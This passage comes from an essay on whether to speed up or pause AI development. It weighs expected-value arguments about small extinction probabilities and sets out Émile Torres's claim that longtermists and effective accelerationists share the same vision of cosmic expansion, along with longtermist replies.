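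The objection is more relevant to an individual. One donor or researcher might change the risk by one in a billion, and only the size of the future makes that seem worth a career. But one person's effect is also tiny in much collective action. A single vote rarely decides a national election, and we don't usually conclude that elections are unimportant.

It also has force for people who think extinction is extremely unlikely. Grilo guesses that the chance of human extinction over the next ten years is one in ten million. That implies about 820 expected deaths from extinction among people alive today, compared with 620 million from other causes over the same period. Someone who agrees with him could support a long pause to avoid extinction only by giving enormous weight to a tiny chance of saving the cosmic future.

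Ignoring tiny probabilities can even favour speed. Suppose a year's pause has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, and there is no background risk. By expected value, the pause is worth more than the one ten-billionth of the future it wastes. But the waste is almost certain, so if we treat the one-in-a-billion chance as zero, only the waste remains. This reasoning affects only pauses that are nearly useless, and any realistic background risk would count against them anyway.

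### Are both sides chasing the same utopia?

The philosopher Émile Torres rejects the premise both sides share. In Truthdig, Torres calls their disagreement a "family dispute" between accelerationists and longtermists. Longtermists give great weight to the far future when deciding what to do now. On a map of ideologies five feet across, Torres would put the two groups an inch apart and the field of AI ethics about three feet away. AI ethics researchers study harms that AI already causes, including biased algorithms, exploited workers, disinformation and environmental damage.

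Torres has plenty of evidence that longtermists and effective accelerationists (e/acc) resemble each other. Both groups want civilisation to become as large as possible. MacAskill has written that if future people are well enough off, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good. Ord has proposed adding a fourth level to the Kardashev scale, for a civilisation that uses the energy of the whole universe. Verdon and a colleague describe the loss of all consciousness as the worst possible outcome, a claim longtermists could easily have made. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in 2023, called himself "basically e/acc" on everything except human-level AI. Torres considers both groups dangerous and hopes neither will control the future.

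Longtermists reply that they don't favour technology for its own sake. *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* says they want differential progress, with protective technologies arriving before dangerous ones. They prefer this because they assume that stopping technology altogether is very hard or impossible. The paper admits that people can reasonably question that assumption.

This answers the charge that longtermists simply want growth, but not Torres's objection to the future they want. Many people feel no duty to create trillions of digital minds, so an argument that starts from such a duty gives them no reason to hurry or to wait. They still have to decide how fast to build AI, and they may have other reasons for choosing a pace, such as wanting a cure for a parent's cancer or fearing that AI will kill their children.

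People who share the cosmic vision can favour opposite policies even when they are close together on Torres's map. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded an institute in 2000 with the stated mission of accelerating progress towards artificial intelligence. He later became convinced that AI would probably kill everyone, and for that reason he now calls for a ban, though his hopes for humanity's future in space have stayed much the same.
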